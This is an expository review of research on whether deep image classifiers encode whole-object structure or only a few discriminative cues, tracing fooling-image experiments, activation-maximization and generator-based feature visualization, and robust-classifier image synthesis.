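# Do image classifiers learn whole objects or only a few telltale features? The evidence since the "easily fooled" experiments

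## Fooling images and the claim that classifiers learn only a few features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "school bus", "starfish" or "bell pepper". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the millions of numbers in the chain until the network's answers mostly match the labels on a set of photographs. Nobody programs in a definition of a school bus, so researchers have to run experiments on the trained network to find out what it has learned about school buses.

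Researchers have disagreed for more than ten years about what image classifiers learn. Training might give a network a fairly accurate representation of a whole object, such as a school bus as a long box on wheels with a row of windows. Or the network might learn only a few cues that happen to separate school buses from the other classes, such as yellow with black stripes, and nothing about how the parts of a bus fit together. The few-features hypothesis is the claim that a classifier learns only a small set of such cues for each class, and not the overall structure of its objects.

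Much of the case that classifiers learn only a few features goes back to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. In that paper, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pictures that look to people like television static or abstract wallpaper, but that a well-known classifier assigned to familiar classes with more than 99% confidence. They called these fooling images, meaning images that people cannot recognize but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. They presented the work at a computer vision conference in June 2015, and later papers usually date it to that year. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on newer networks and could still fool all of them.

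### From pixels to a confidence score

Most of the research on this question uses ImageNet, a public collection of labeled photographs. The 2012 version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and about 130 of them are kinds of dog and cat. Nguyen and colleagues also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images.

Their main target was AlexNet, a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. The next layer slides its own filters across those maps, so later units respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A unit is one neuron or channel of the network, and its activation is a number or a map of numbers. AlexNet has about 60 million adjustable parameters, and its last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a map of 13 by 13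 numbers (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*). Three more layers follow, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last of these has 1,000 units, one per class. A vision transformer, a more recent design, cuts the image into small square patches and at every layer updates its description of each patch using the descriptions of all the others. Gupta and colleagues fooled networks of both designs.

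The final activations can be any numbers, and a formula called softmax turns them into confidences. If x is the image, y the class, and a_i the activation of the output unit for class i, then

p(y = i | x) = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Only the differences between activations matter. If one unit leads each of the other 999 by 12, its class receives a confidence of 99.4%, and it makes no difference whether the activations are 12 against 0 or 2 against −10. The confidences also add up to 100% for every picture, because the list has no entry for "none of these". A network could in principle respond to static by spreading the total evenly, at 0.1% per class. But nothing in the formula makes it do so.

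Training fits AlexNet to estimate p(y|x), the probability of each label given a picture, and a model of this kind is discriminative. A generative model covers the picture as well. It represents the joint probability of picture and label, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey, write as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The extra term p(x) measures how probable the picture is. It would be tiny for static, so a system that had the term could discount any label it gave the static. AlexNet has no such term. Its training also doesn't directly reward learning anything about a class beyond what helps to separate it from the other 999, which made the few-features hypothesis somewhat plausible before it was tested.

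### The 2015 experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already discovered adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a natural image chosen to change the classifier's answer. They took a series of correctly classified photographs and, with changes too faint for people to notice, made the classifier label them "ostrich". Nguyen and colleagues instead used a search to build images from scratch, without a starting photograph. They write that they had hoped the results would be recognizable.

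The search uses an evolutionary algorithm that keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks an image from the archive, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. The altered image replaces the archived image for every class in which it scores higher. The algorithm uses only the network's output confidences.

In one version of the experiment, the algorithm started from random noise and altered pixels independently, producing images that look like static. In fewer than 50 generations, it found images for every digit that a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more.

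The other version evolved images produced by compositional pattern-producing networks, small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its color. One change to such a network alters many pixels together, so its images tend to have symmetry and repetition. Nguyen and colleagues had reason to expect that this encoding could produce images recognizable to both people and AlexNet. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used the same kind of generator to breed pictures of recognizable things, and AlexNet's top label for those pictures often agreed with the breeder's. Most of the images evolved in the experiment were unrecognizable to people, but AlexNet's confidence in its labels was far higher than in the first version, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Its median confidence on 50,000 real validation photographs was 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

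These patterns share features with the classes they are mistaken for. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. Someone who already knows the label can often work out which feature led the classifier to choose it. Nguyen and colleagues call such features discriminative, meaning that they help separate one class from the others. The search only has to produce these features for the classifier to assign the label.

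The method worked poorly for dogs and cats, and the authors offer two possible explanations. The network had trained on many pictures of these animals, so it may have fitted them better. The difficulty may instead have come from the softmax, because an image for "Japanese spaniel" has to score higher for that class than for "Blenheim spaniel" and every other small dog. If competition between breeds was the cause, the amount of detail a fooling image needs depends on how similar the rival classes are.

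Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which requires access to the network's internals. It computes how to change each pixel to raise the chosen output, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, it reached 99.99% confidence with images that were again mostly unrecognizable. When the researchers penalized extreme pixel values and added some blurring, the images became easier to recognize and the confidences fell slightly.

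To test whether the images exploit something about the classes or only the accidents of one network, the researchers passed them to other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting values gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper network of the same period, the share fell to 20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other. So some of what the search found is common to networks trained on the same photographs, but a good deal is not. Both AlexNet copies were at least 99% confident in only 6.1% of cases, and when they agreed on a label, the network used in the search nearly always had the higher confidence.

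To test whether retraining would help, Nguyen et al. added a class for fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and evolved new images to fool it. Retraining did not help on MNIST. They repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks and fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but median confidence in the new fooling images was still 99.15%. On ImageNet, with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

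That drop is large, but nothing suggests that the retrained network had learned more about the structure of objects such as starfish. It also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the fooling class, because it had learned to detect the style of the pattern generator. Its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

### From repeated parts to missing structure

The claim about global structure, meaning which parts an object has, how many, and how they are arranged, rests on a separate, smaller experiment. Many of the evolved images repeat one motif. Pattern-producing networks tend to repeat motifs anyway, so the repetition might have had no effect on AlexNet's confidence. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through AlexNet again. Confidence dropped slightly in many images, which showed that the extra copies had been raising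 it. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a similar earlier result, in which gradient ascent on the fox class produced fox ears scattered across the picture.

The authors argue that, because natural images rarely contain many pairs of fox ears or endless remote-control buttons, a network that had properly learned how a fox is built should have lower confidence when the ears are repeated. AlexNet's confidence rose with repetition. They conclude that such networks tend to learn "low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects".

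The argument assumes that a network with knowledge of how an object's parts fit together would give a malformed picture low confidence. A softmax classifier need not do so, because its confidences depend only on the differences between the activations of its output units. A picture with eight ears and no body is a poor match for a fox, but also for a wolf, a teapot or a school bus. If the malformation lowered every activation by 5, the confidences would stay the same and the ears would still favor "fox". The network could detect that something was wrong with the picture without showing it in the output. In practice the penalty is unlikely to be equal for all classes, so this is a possibility rather than an account of what AlexNet does. It still means that high confidence in a malformed picture doesn't prove that a network lacks knowledge of structure.

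Removing copies of the motif lowered AlexNet's confidence only slightly, so the remaining copies accounted for most of it. This is good evidence that a local motif can be enough for AlexNet to label an image confidently, and it rules out a fox unit that responds only to a single well-formed fox. It is much weaker evidence about what else the network has learned about foxes. The edited images were also unusual, because they came from a search that selected for high scores and did not require any resemblance to real objects.

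### How the claim changed in the retelling

The 2015 paper stresses the variety of the features and does not say that they are few. Separate runs of evolution found different-looking images for the same classes, and the authors infer that each class has many discriminative features for a search to exploit. They also recommend the method as a way to display the diversity of what a network has learned.

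Stronger versions of the claim soon appeared. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), reprinted from Wired in January, drew on an interview with Clune to report that networks come up with a handful of cues for each object, any one of which can trigger a confident answer. *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns* (Steele, 2015), a Cornell press release from March, quoted Yosinski as saying that the networks encode "only the knowledge necessary to tell fire trucks apart from other classes", and not the knowledge needed to produce a picture of one. His statement covers everything the network contains, well beyond low- and middle-level features.

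By June, Yosinski and colleagues described the idea as an often-cited explanation, giving the example of a network that detects jaguars by their spots and ignores their four legs, and they already offered synthesized images as evidence against it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, refer to a "sparse set" of discriminative features in their introduction. In their discussion, they write that scientists had concluded from fooling images that networks learn only "a few, discriminative features per class (e.g. color or texture)", and they cite their own earlier paper for this. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, restate the claim in nearly the same terms, again with color and texture as the examples. Both 2016 papers argue against the claim, which may be why they state it more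 sharply than the original does. The 2019 survey leaves open whether the network ever learned the whole pepper or only local parts such as shiny green skin.

These versions differ on how many features a network learns per class, whether those features include shape as well as color and texture, and whether they are local or extend over the whole object. A network with five hundred local features for "fox" and no record of their arrangement would fit the 2015 wording but contradict the 2016 wording. The fooling images suggest that the features are numerous, and some, like the stitching on the baseball, are parts with their own shape. The 2015 experiments best support the claim that local features strongly influence classification. Later authors usually attack or defend a stronger claim than the 2015 paper made, that networks learn only a few features and no global structure.

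### Encoded, used and sufficient

Participants in the dispute also conflate three properties of a feature. A feature is encoded if someone can read it from the network's activations, used if the decision depends on it, and sufficient if it alone can produce a confident answer.

A woman is looking for a friend's car in a full car park. She could sketch the car from memory, a gray hatchback with five doors and a dent near the back wheel, so all of those details are encoded. But she looks for its orange roof box. If her friend has taken the box off, she may walk straight past, so her decision uses the box. If she sees only an orange roof box above a hedge, she is certain she has found the car, so the box is also sufficient. The license plate would be sufficient too, but she never reads it. She does use the color gray, since she skips every red car, but gray alone is not sufficient. Anyone with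 the same roof box could fool her, but that would not show that she doesn't know how many doors her friend's car has.

Fooling images show that certain features are sufficient for a classification, and removing repeated motifs shows that AlexNet's output depends on those motifs in images that contain little else. Neither result establishes what the network encodes, which is the subject of Yosinski's remark about fire trucks and the 2016 wordings. The researchers drew part of this distinction in a 2015 NVIDIA interview, *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*. They had found a way to synthesize recognizable images for a unit, and explained that such images help to show what the unit has learned but do not solve the fooling problem, because unrecognizable images can still activate the same unit.

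Ordinary photographs cannot separate the three facts either. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. The response alone does not show whether the grass contributed to it. To find out, researchers have to change the image, the training data or the network, and the few-features hypothesis makes different predictions for each kind of change.

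| Test | What the few-features hypothesis predicts | Fact it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesize an image that strongly activates a class unit, while keeping it close to natural images | Scattered fragments and textures, with no coherent object unless the constraint itself supplies one | Encoded |
| Train a small model to read shape or parts from the hidden layers | Class cues are readable; the number and arrangement of parts are not | Encoded |
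| Plant two cues in the training images, each enough to identify the class | The network picks up one cue and keeps no trace of the other | Encoded and used |
| Remove shape, texture or color, or combine the shape of one class with the texture of another | Answers follow texture or color, and outlines alone fail | Used |
| Shuffle the parts of an object | Answers hardly change as long as the parts survive | Used |
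| Ask people to match fooling images to labels | No firm prediction, since the cues need not be visible to people | Sufficient |

The hypothesis can fail outright only on its predictions about what the network encodes. It holds that the network does not learn global structure, so clear evidence that the hidden layers encode the arrangement of an object's parts would refute it, even if the network did not use that information in its answers. Tests of what the network uses cannot confirm the hypothesis. If a classifier gives the same answer when an object's parts are shuffled, it does not rely on their arrangement for those images, but it may still have learned it. In that case, a weaker hypothesis would survive, namely that classifiers learn a good deal about whole objects but decide mostly by a few cues.

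## Images synthesized from ordinary classifiers, 2015 to 2016

Researchers can test what a classifier encodes by examining an image synthesized to make one of its class units respond strongly. Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent to do this in their 2015 paper and mostly got fooling images. They and various co-authors then added constraints to the search that kept the images closer to photographs. By the end of 2016, many of the images were nearly photographic, and the group had rejected its hypothesis that networks ignore global structure.

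### Why an unconstrained search gives noise

Activation maximization means searching for an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) to interpret what the upper layers of a network represent.

Write a_i(x) for the activation of unit i when the network receives image x. The search uses gradient ascent, usually starting from a random image:

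x ← x + η ∂a_i/∂x

The derivative gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, and η sets the step size. The network's weights (the parameters adjusted during training) stay fixed. AlexNet's input has 227 by 227 pixels with three color values each, so the search can adjust 154,587 numbers independently.

Without constraints, the search usually produces noise. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show the fine-grained pattern that resulted for the "bell pepper" unit.

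None of the several explanations for this depends on how much the network has learned about peppers. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, point out that for each natural image, many unnatural ones produce the same activations in a given layer. Even if a unit responded best to a single well-formed pepper, it would respond just as well to many patterns that no camera would record, and a search from random pixels is far more likely to find one of those. According to the 2019 survey, changing pixels independently can easily raise the activation by adding another patch of shiny green skin. Turning the whole picture into one pepper would take coordinated changes across it.

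Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest a reason why the noise is so fine-grained. AlexNet's first layer has filters for coarse and fine edges. On ordinary photographs, the five coarsest filters had an average activation of 90, and the five finest had 5.4. A unit in the next layer that combines both kinds probably needs larger weights on the fine filters, or they would hardly affect it. The derivative passes back through the same weights, so it is larger for fine patterns, and the search fills the image with them.

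To avoid the noise, researchers subtract a penalty R(x), which is larger the less x resembles a natural image:

x* = argmax_x [ a_i(x) − R(x) ]

In practice Yosinski and colleagues replace the penalty with an operation r that makes any image slightly more natural, and alternate it with the gradient step:

x ← r( x + η ∂a_i/∂x )

An image prior is any constraint or model that keeps a synthesized image close to natural images in this way. The name refers to p(x), the term that a generative model has and a classifier lacks. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, describe the whole family of methods in these terms. Each step of the search moves toward more probable pictures, toward higher confidence in class y, and sometimes a little at random:

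x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

Setting ε₁ to zero treats all pictures as equally probable and produces a fooling image. The classifier supplies p(y|x), and the researchers supply p(x). When the search produces a whole fox, the dispute is whether the classifier's p(y|x) favored whole foxes or favored only a few fox cues, which p(x) then completed.

### Hand-written constraints

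Yosinski and colleagues tried four simple operations for r. One shrinks every pixel value by a small fraction to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. Another blurs the image slightly every few steps to remove fine-grained noise. The other two blank out unimportant pixels so that only the main object stays visible. One of these removes the pixels with the weakest colors, and the other removes those that contribute least to the unit's activation. Measuring the contributions exactly would mean rerunning the network without each pixel in turn, more than 50,000 times per image, so the researchers estimated each one by multiplying the pixel's value by the activation's derivative with respect to that pixel.

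They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. The combination they judged best on its own did little more than blur the image slightly every fourth step. They report that a viewer can guess the class from a set of the resulting images in nearly every case, and that some of the beetles have structure spanning over 100 pixels, almost half the width of the image.

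Blurring makes neighboring pixels more alike but adds no information about beetles, so if pixels 100 apart fit together as parts of one beetle, that information must have come from the classifier. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that earlier image priors may have been too weak, and that a classifier's weights hold a good deal of information about what its training images look like. In their jaguar example, the weights encode the spots and, to some extent, the four legs.

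The beetle images are good evidence against the idea that class units respond only to small patches of color or texture, because the image prior is so simple. The researchers picked the images by hand, which can make a rare success look common, but they would be unlikely to find a beetle to pick if the network encoded only beetle-colored patches. It is more doubtful that the result extends to jaguars. A beetle seen from above is compact and has nearly the same outline in every photograph, so a unit could respond to it as one large pattern. A jaguar's legs move, overlap and disappear behind grass. Encoding that a jaguar has four legs is harder, and the beetle images are no evidence that AlexNet can do it.

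### A separate search for each kind of pepper

Images from these methods still often contained fragments that did not fit together, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. In their 2016 paper on multifaceted visualization, Nguyen and colleagues traced part of the problem to variety within classes. The bell peppers in ImageNet are red, green or yellow, whole or cut open, alone or in heaps, and a single unit has to respond to all of them. When the search starts from noise, nothing determines which kind of pepper it produces, so one corner of the image may develop toward a red pepper and another toward a green one.

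Their method separates the kinds before the search begins:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of a class through the network and record, for each image, the 4,096 activations of the layer just before the output.
2. Reduce these to two numbers per image, so that similar images lie close together on a plane, and divide the plane into ten clusters.
3. In each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the center, pixel by pixel.
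4. Run activation maximization from that blurry average instead of from noise.

The ten images for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on white, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. For "movie theater" the method produced rows of seats and a facade at night. The colors are more natural than before, and the objects are more coherent. The authors conclude that networks trained on labels "act more like generative models", in that they learn the global structure, details and context of objects.

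However, the average image is itself an image prior, and it contains information about the class. The paper acknowledges that it may provide some of the global structure. In one example, a version of the search that favors the center of the picture started without an average image and produced a milk can with nothing around it. When it started from an average with a blurry brown surface, it produced a milk can on a table, and the table evidently came from the average.

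In other cases, the search departed from its starting point. The cheeseburger and the milk can came out smaller than the outlines in their average images. When the search started from a blend of two ostrich photographs, one of large heads against the sky and one of distant birds on a plain, it usually settled on one of the two scenes but with a different number of ostriches. The validation images that activated the "ostrich" unit most strongly also included clusters of other animals, and these gave the most telling results. Starting from an average of other birds, or of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, the search still produced ostriches. Those averages contained no ostrich, so the ostriches must have come from the classifier.

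The classifier determined what the milk can looked like, but the search procedure ensured that there was only one. The authors introduced the preference for the center because the search otherwise kept adding copies. At each step, the gradient both sharpened the ostriches already in the image and started new ones. They got a single object by beginning with a heavy blur, which leaves one large shape, and then refining mainly the middle of the picture. The multifaceted images therefore do not contradict the 2015 observation that repeated parts raise a network's confidence.

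### Searching through a generator

The most realistic images of the period came from replacing the hand-written constraints with a generator, a second neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained such generators to reverse AlexNet. They ran photographs through AlexNet up to a chosen layer and trained a generator to reproduce each photograph from the activations at that layer.

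The training combined three penalties. The first measured the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures. The second measured the difference between the activations they produced in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The third used a discriminator, a network trained at the same time to tell generated pictures from real photographs, and penalized the generator whenever the discriminator succeeded. With the pixel penalty alone, the pictures were blurred averages of all the possibilities. With the pixel penalty and the discriminator, they were sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph. With the pixel and activation penalties but no discriminator, they were noisy.

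The reconstructions preserved the colors and positions of large objects, even when the generator received only the activations of AlexNet's final layer. A generator can learn from its training what apples generally look like, but the position of an apple in a photograph it has never seen must come from the activations. Even AlexNet's output therefore encodes something about an object's position.

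Nguyen and colleagues used one of these generators as an image prior for activation maximization. Its input, the code, has 4,096 numbers and corresponds to the first of AlexNet's three fully connected layers. Each unit in that layer takes input from the whole picture. Write c for the code and G(c) for the picture that the generator makes from it. The search looks for

c* = argmax_c [ a_i(G(c)) − λ‖c‖ ]

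with λ = 0.005, so that the second term only mildly discourages large values. At each step the generator turns the current code into a picture, the classifier computes the activation of the chosen unit, and the derivative passes back through the classifier and then through the generator to show how each number in the code should change. Both networks stay fixed. The researchers also kept every number in the code between zero and three standard deviations of that unit's activation on real photographs, which improved the pictures considerably.

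The search can now reach only pictures that the generator can make, so it cannot end in static. Changing one number in the code alters the whole picture, so the pixels no longer vary independently. Many of the results, such as a table lamp with base and shade or a brambling (a small finch), look almost like photographs. The researchers also looked for the training image most similar to each synthesized one, both in its pixels and in the activations of each of the network's eight layers, and found no sign that the method was copying.

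"Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks" (2016) states that the network captures "a great amount of fine detail and global structure" even at its output layer, and contrasts this with the 2015 hypothesis that classifiers learn only a few telltale features. Two of the five authors, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had built the generator, and the other three had written the 2015 paper.

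### Does the structure come from the generator?

The generator had trained on photographs, which contain whole birds. Suppose the "brambling" unit responded only to orange next to black and white stripes. The search would then favor any picture with that combination of colors. But the generator can make little except realistic pictures, where those colors mostly occur on birds, so the result might well be a complete brambling with a beak and two legs. The picture would look like evidence against the few-features hypothesis even though the hypothesis was true of the classifier.

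Several results suggest that the generator contributes a good deal to the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that reversed different layers of the network. Codes for convolutional layers produced pictures made of repeated fragments, while codes for fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The class units were the same, so the difference must come from the generator and its code. They explain that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small region, so the search has to tune many regions with nothing to determine whether the picture should contain one robin or four. Numbers in a fully connected code can represent the count, position and size of objects.

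That explanation partly answers the objection, because the code consists of AlexNet's own activations. If changing a few of them turns four robins into one, that hidden layer encodes the number of robins. But it doesn't follow that the "robin" unit responds more strongly to one bird than to four, or that its response depends on the number at all.

The authors also trained networks on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet, until they classified all of their training images correctly. These networks classified 20.2% and 31.5% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for the network trained on the full set. With the same generator, their pictures were worse than the full network's, so the classifier clearly matters. But even the pictures from the network trained on 10% were still recognizable. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* found that giving more weight to the prior, p(x), moved the pictures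 away from the chosen class and toward generic realistic images. The prior can evidently produce realistic images with little help from the class unit.

The researchers' main control tested whether the generator would turn unnatural training data into natural pictures. They trained three networks of AlexNet's design, each on 2,000 classes. In each network, 1,000 of these were the ordinary ImageNet classes and the other 1,000 contained altered versions of the same images:

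| Alteration | What the altered-class units produced |
|---|---|
| Each image cut into quarters and put back together in random order | Cut-up objects |
| Color channels swapped | Objects in the swapped colors |
| Image blurred | Objects with the fine detail washed out |

In all three networks, the units for ordinary classes often gave coherent, sharp pictures in natural colors. The same generator produced the pictures for all three, and it had never been trained on altered images.

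So the generator can make pictures of cut-up objects, and does when the class unit responds to them. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that every search ends in a well-formed object regardless of the classifier. But only the quartered images are relevant to global structure, because color and sharpness are local properties.

The labels are also a problem, because the network had to tell bramblings from cut-up bramblings, which ordinary ImageNet training never requires. It could do this by learning how the parts of a bird are arranged, or by detecting the straight seams where the quarters meet. If it learned the arrangement, it may have done so because the extra classes made arrangement useful for telling classes apart. The coherent birds from this network are therefore weak evidence about a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes. A network trained only on cut-up images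 would have been a better control, because it would not have needed to detect the cutting, and any intact birds in its pictures could have come only from the generator.

A different test used a network with AlexNet's design that other researchers had trained to recognize 205 types of place. The ImageNet generator produced recognizable scenes for this network's units, including ballrooms and jail cells. The generator had never trained on the places dataset, so the classifier must have guided it to combine what it could already make in new ways. However, ImageNet photographs have backgrounds, and the generator may have learned from them how walls, floors and windows go together.

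### Classes that came out as blobs of texture

For many classes, the method did not produce a whole object. Dogs often came out as blobs of fur rather than animals standing on four legs, and school buses tended to sit off to one side of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues published 120 randomly chosen images alongside their selected ones, so readers can see such failures.

Their explanation is that the training images for these classes rarely show the whole object in a standard view, which they call a canonical image. They give the share of canonical images for ten classes:

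| Images often not canonical | Share of canonical training images | Images often canonical | Share of canonical training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The pattern fits the explanation, although ten classes are few and cup and joystick have almost the same share with different results.

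To test the explanation, the researchers took the five classes in the left half of the table, moved each one's canonical images into a new class, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. Only about 26 of the roughly 1,300 school bus images (2%) were canonical, so they added altered copies. The new units produced entire school buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The old units, trained without the canonical images, produced pictures much like the earlier blobs.

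This shows that the generator can make a whole terrier when a unit responds to one. But if the method accurately reflects what a unit has learned, as the authors argue, then the original "Irish terrier" unit responds most strongly to something like a close-up of fur, as the few-features hypothesis predicts. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so the coat is much more useful than the legs for telling an Irish terrier from the many other dogs in ImageNet. Splitting the classes does not show which of the two explanations is correct, because the new labels again required the network to separate whole animals from partial views. A unit's strongest response also does not reveal everything the network encodes about terriers.

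The synthesized images for "hartebeest" and "impala", two kinds of antelope, closely resemble each other, and those for Indian and African elephants are almost impossible to tell apart. If the units responded only to features that separate each class from the class most like it, these images should have differed clearly. The search maximized the activation before the softmax, so it did not penalize features that the two classes share. When the researchers maximized the softmax confidence instead, preliminary results showed distinctive patterns. The same network can yield an image of a typical elephant or a pattern that separates the two kinds, depending on which value the search maximizes.

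### Pictures judged by eye

Almost all of this evidence depends on people judging the pictures to be coherent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to measure how interpretable an image is. They chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and most of the published examples are selected. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a recognizable image is not evidence that the unit responds more strongly to such images.

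*Plug & Play Generative Networks* tests synthesized images with a separate classifier instead of judging them by eye. Nguyen and colleagues first reproduced the generator method and found that its pictures of a class varied little. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every image was a close-up of a flower head against green, much like the nine training photographs that most activate the cardoon unit. They then added a learned model of which generator input codes are realistic, which made the pictures more varied. They tested the results on Inception, a Google network that had not been used to make them. Inception identified the intended class in 59.6% of the synthesized images, compared with 76.1% for real images. In the 2015 experiments, AlexNet and GoogLeNet had agreed on only about a fifth of the fooling images.

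So the synthesized images contain features that a different network also associates with the class. But Inception is an ImageNet classifier too. If such networks classify images by a few local features, Inception would assign a picture with the right fur or feathers to the class however its parts were arranged, so the measurement can't settle the question of global structure. The image prior also didn't fully prevent fooling. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some of the synthesized pictures were unrecognizable but still scored high for the intended caption.

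The results also depended heavily on the network. Nguyen and colleagues applied their generator, trained on features of an AlexNet variant, to GoogLeNet and to the still deeper 50-layer ResNet. GoogLeNet had the right class among its top five answers for 88.9% of photographs and ResNet for 93.3%, compared with about 80% for the AlexNet variant. Yet the generated pictures got worse as the network's design moved further from AlexNet's. They suggest that the generator may be too closely fitted to AlexNet's features, or that the derivative becomes less useful after passing back through so many layers. If either is right, poor pictures from ResNet are no evidence that it encodes less about objects. By the same reasoning, the quality of AlexNet's pictures partly reflects how well the generator matches it. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful image prior raises the risk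 of misleading pictures, because it is unclear whether a given feature of a picture comes from the prior, the network or both.

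## Image synthesis without a learned generator

It was unclear how much of the structure in the 2016 images came from the generator, so later researchers removed it to see whether recognizable objects would still appear. With no constraint at all, such objects usually do not appear. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) still obtained random-looking images with near-perfect class scores. Objects did appear when researchers changed either how the network was trained or how the search builds up an image.

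### Robust classifiers

A robust classifier is a classifier trained on adversarially perturbed images so that small perturbations rarely change its answer. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average loss L, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label y falls. Robust training minimizes the worst loss that a small change δ to the image can cause:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

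Here E is the average over the training images, ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change to an image, and ε is a limit small enough that people would hardly notice the change. At each training step, the procedure searches for a damaging change to each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet in this way. To synthesize an image of a class, they drew a random starting image and took 60 gradient steps to raise the network's confidence in that class. They used no blurring, no penalty on unnatural pixels and no generator. They only limited how far the image could move from its starting point, to about 13 times the size of the perturbations used in training. They published randomly chosen samples, which they describe as diverse and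 realistic.

Santurkar and colleagues also scored the samples with two standard measures. The Inception Score is high when the Inception network labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 331.9 for real photographs and 233.1 for BigGAN, the leading generator of the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares Inception's hidden activations on synthesized and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on this measure, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often carry over from one network to another and produce confident labels. The high Inception Score is therefore poor evidence that the images contain whole objects.

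The researchers drew the starting images from a normal distribution fitted to the class's training photographs, so the images already had roughly the right colors in roughly the right places. But the method also worked from other starting points. When the search began with a photograph of one class and raised the score of another, the result resembled the second class. In another experiment, the researchers covered a square of a photograph with its average color and raised the score of the correct class while penalizing changes outside the square. The filled-in regions often looked much like the missing ones. This is better evidence of global structure, because a missing eye, for example, has to go in a particular place. However, the rest of the photograph helps guide the search, and some of the fillings were plainly wrong.

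Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared robust and ordinary ResNets. They took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its activations in the layer before the output matched those of the second. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph often still looked like the first one, even though its activations nearly matched the second's. With the robust network, it came to resemble the second photograph, even when that photograph's class was absent from the training data. Maximizing single units in the same layer of the robust network also produced recognizable features, such as stripes, whether the search began from noise or from a photograph. In the ordinary network, this produced patterns that meant nothing to people.

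These results are strong evidence that training a network to classify photographs can teach it more than a few cues. The robust networks had the same design as the ordinary ones and learned from the same photographs and labels. The search included no image prior, so it could not have supplied the content of the pictures.

The implications for ordinary classifiers are less clear, because robust training changes which features a network learns. It also lowers accuracy. The robust ImageNet network classified only 45% of photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Robust training also does not guarantee that a network learns about objects. Santurkar and colleagues trained one robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, with a different limit on the perturbations, and it seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned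 categorization* (2026) compared robust networks with people using an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, and concluded that robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do.

The same search fails on ordinary networks, but this does not show that they lack knowledge of objects. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same image-dependent quantity to every class unit's activation changes each derivative but not the softmax confidences, so a search that follows those derivatives could end in noise.

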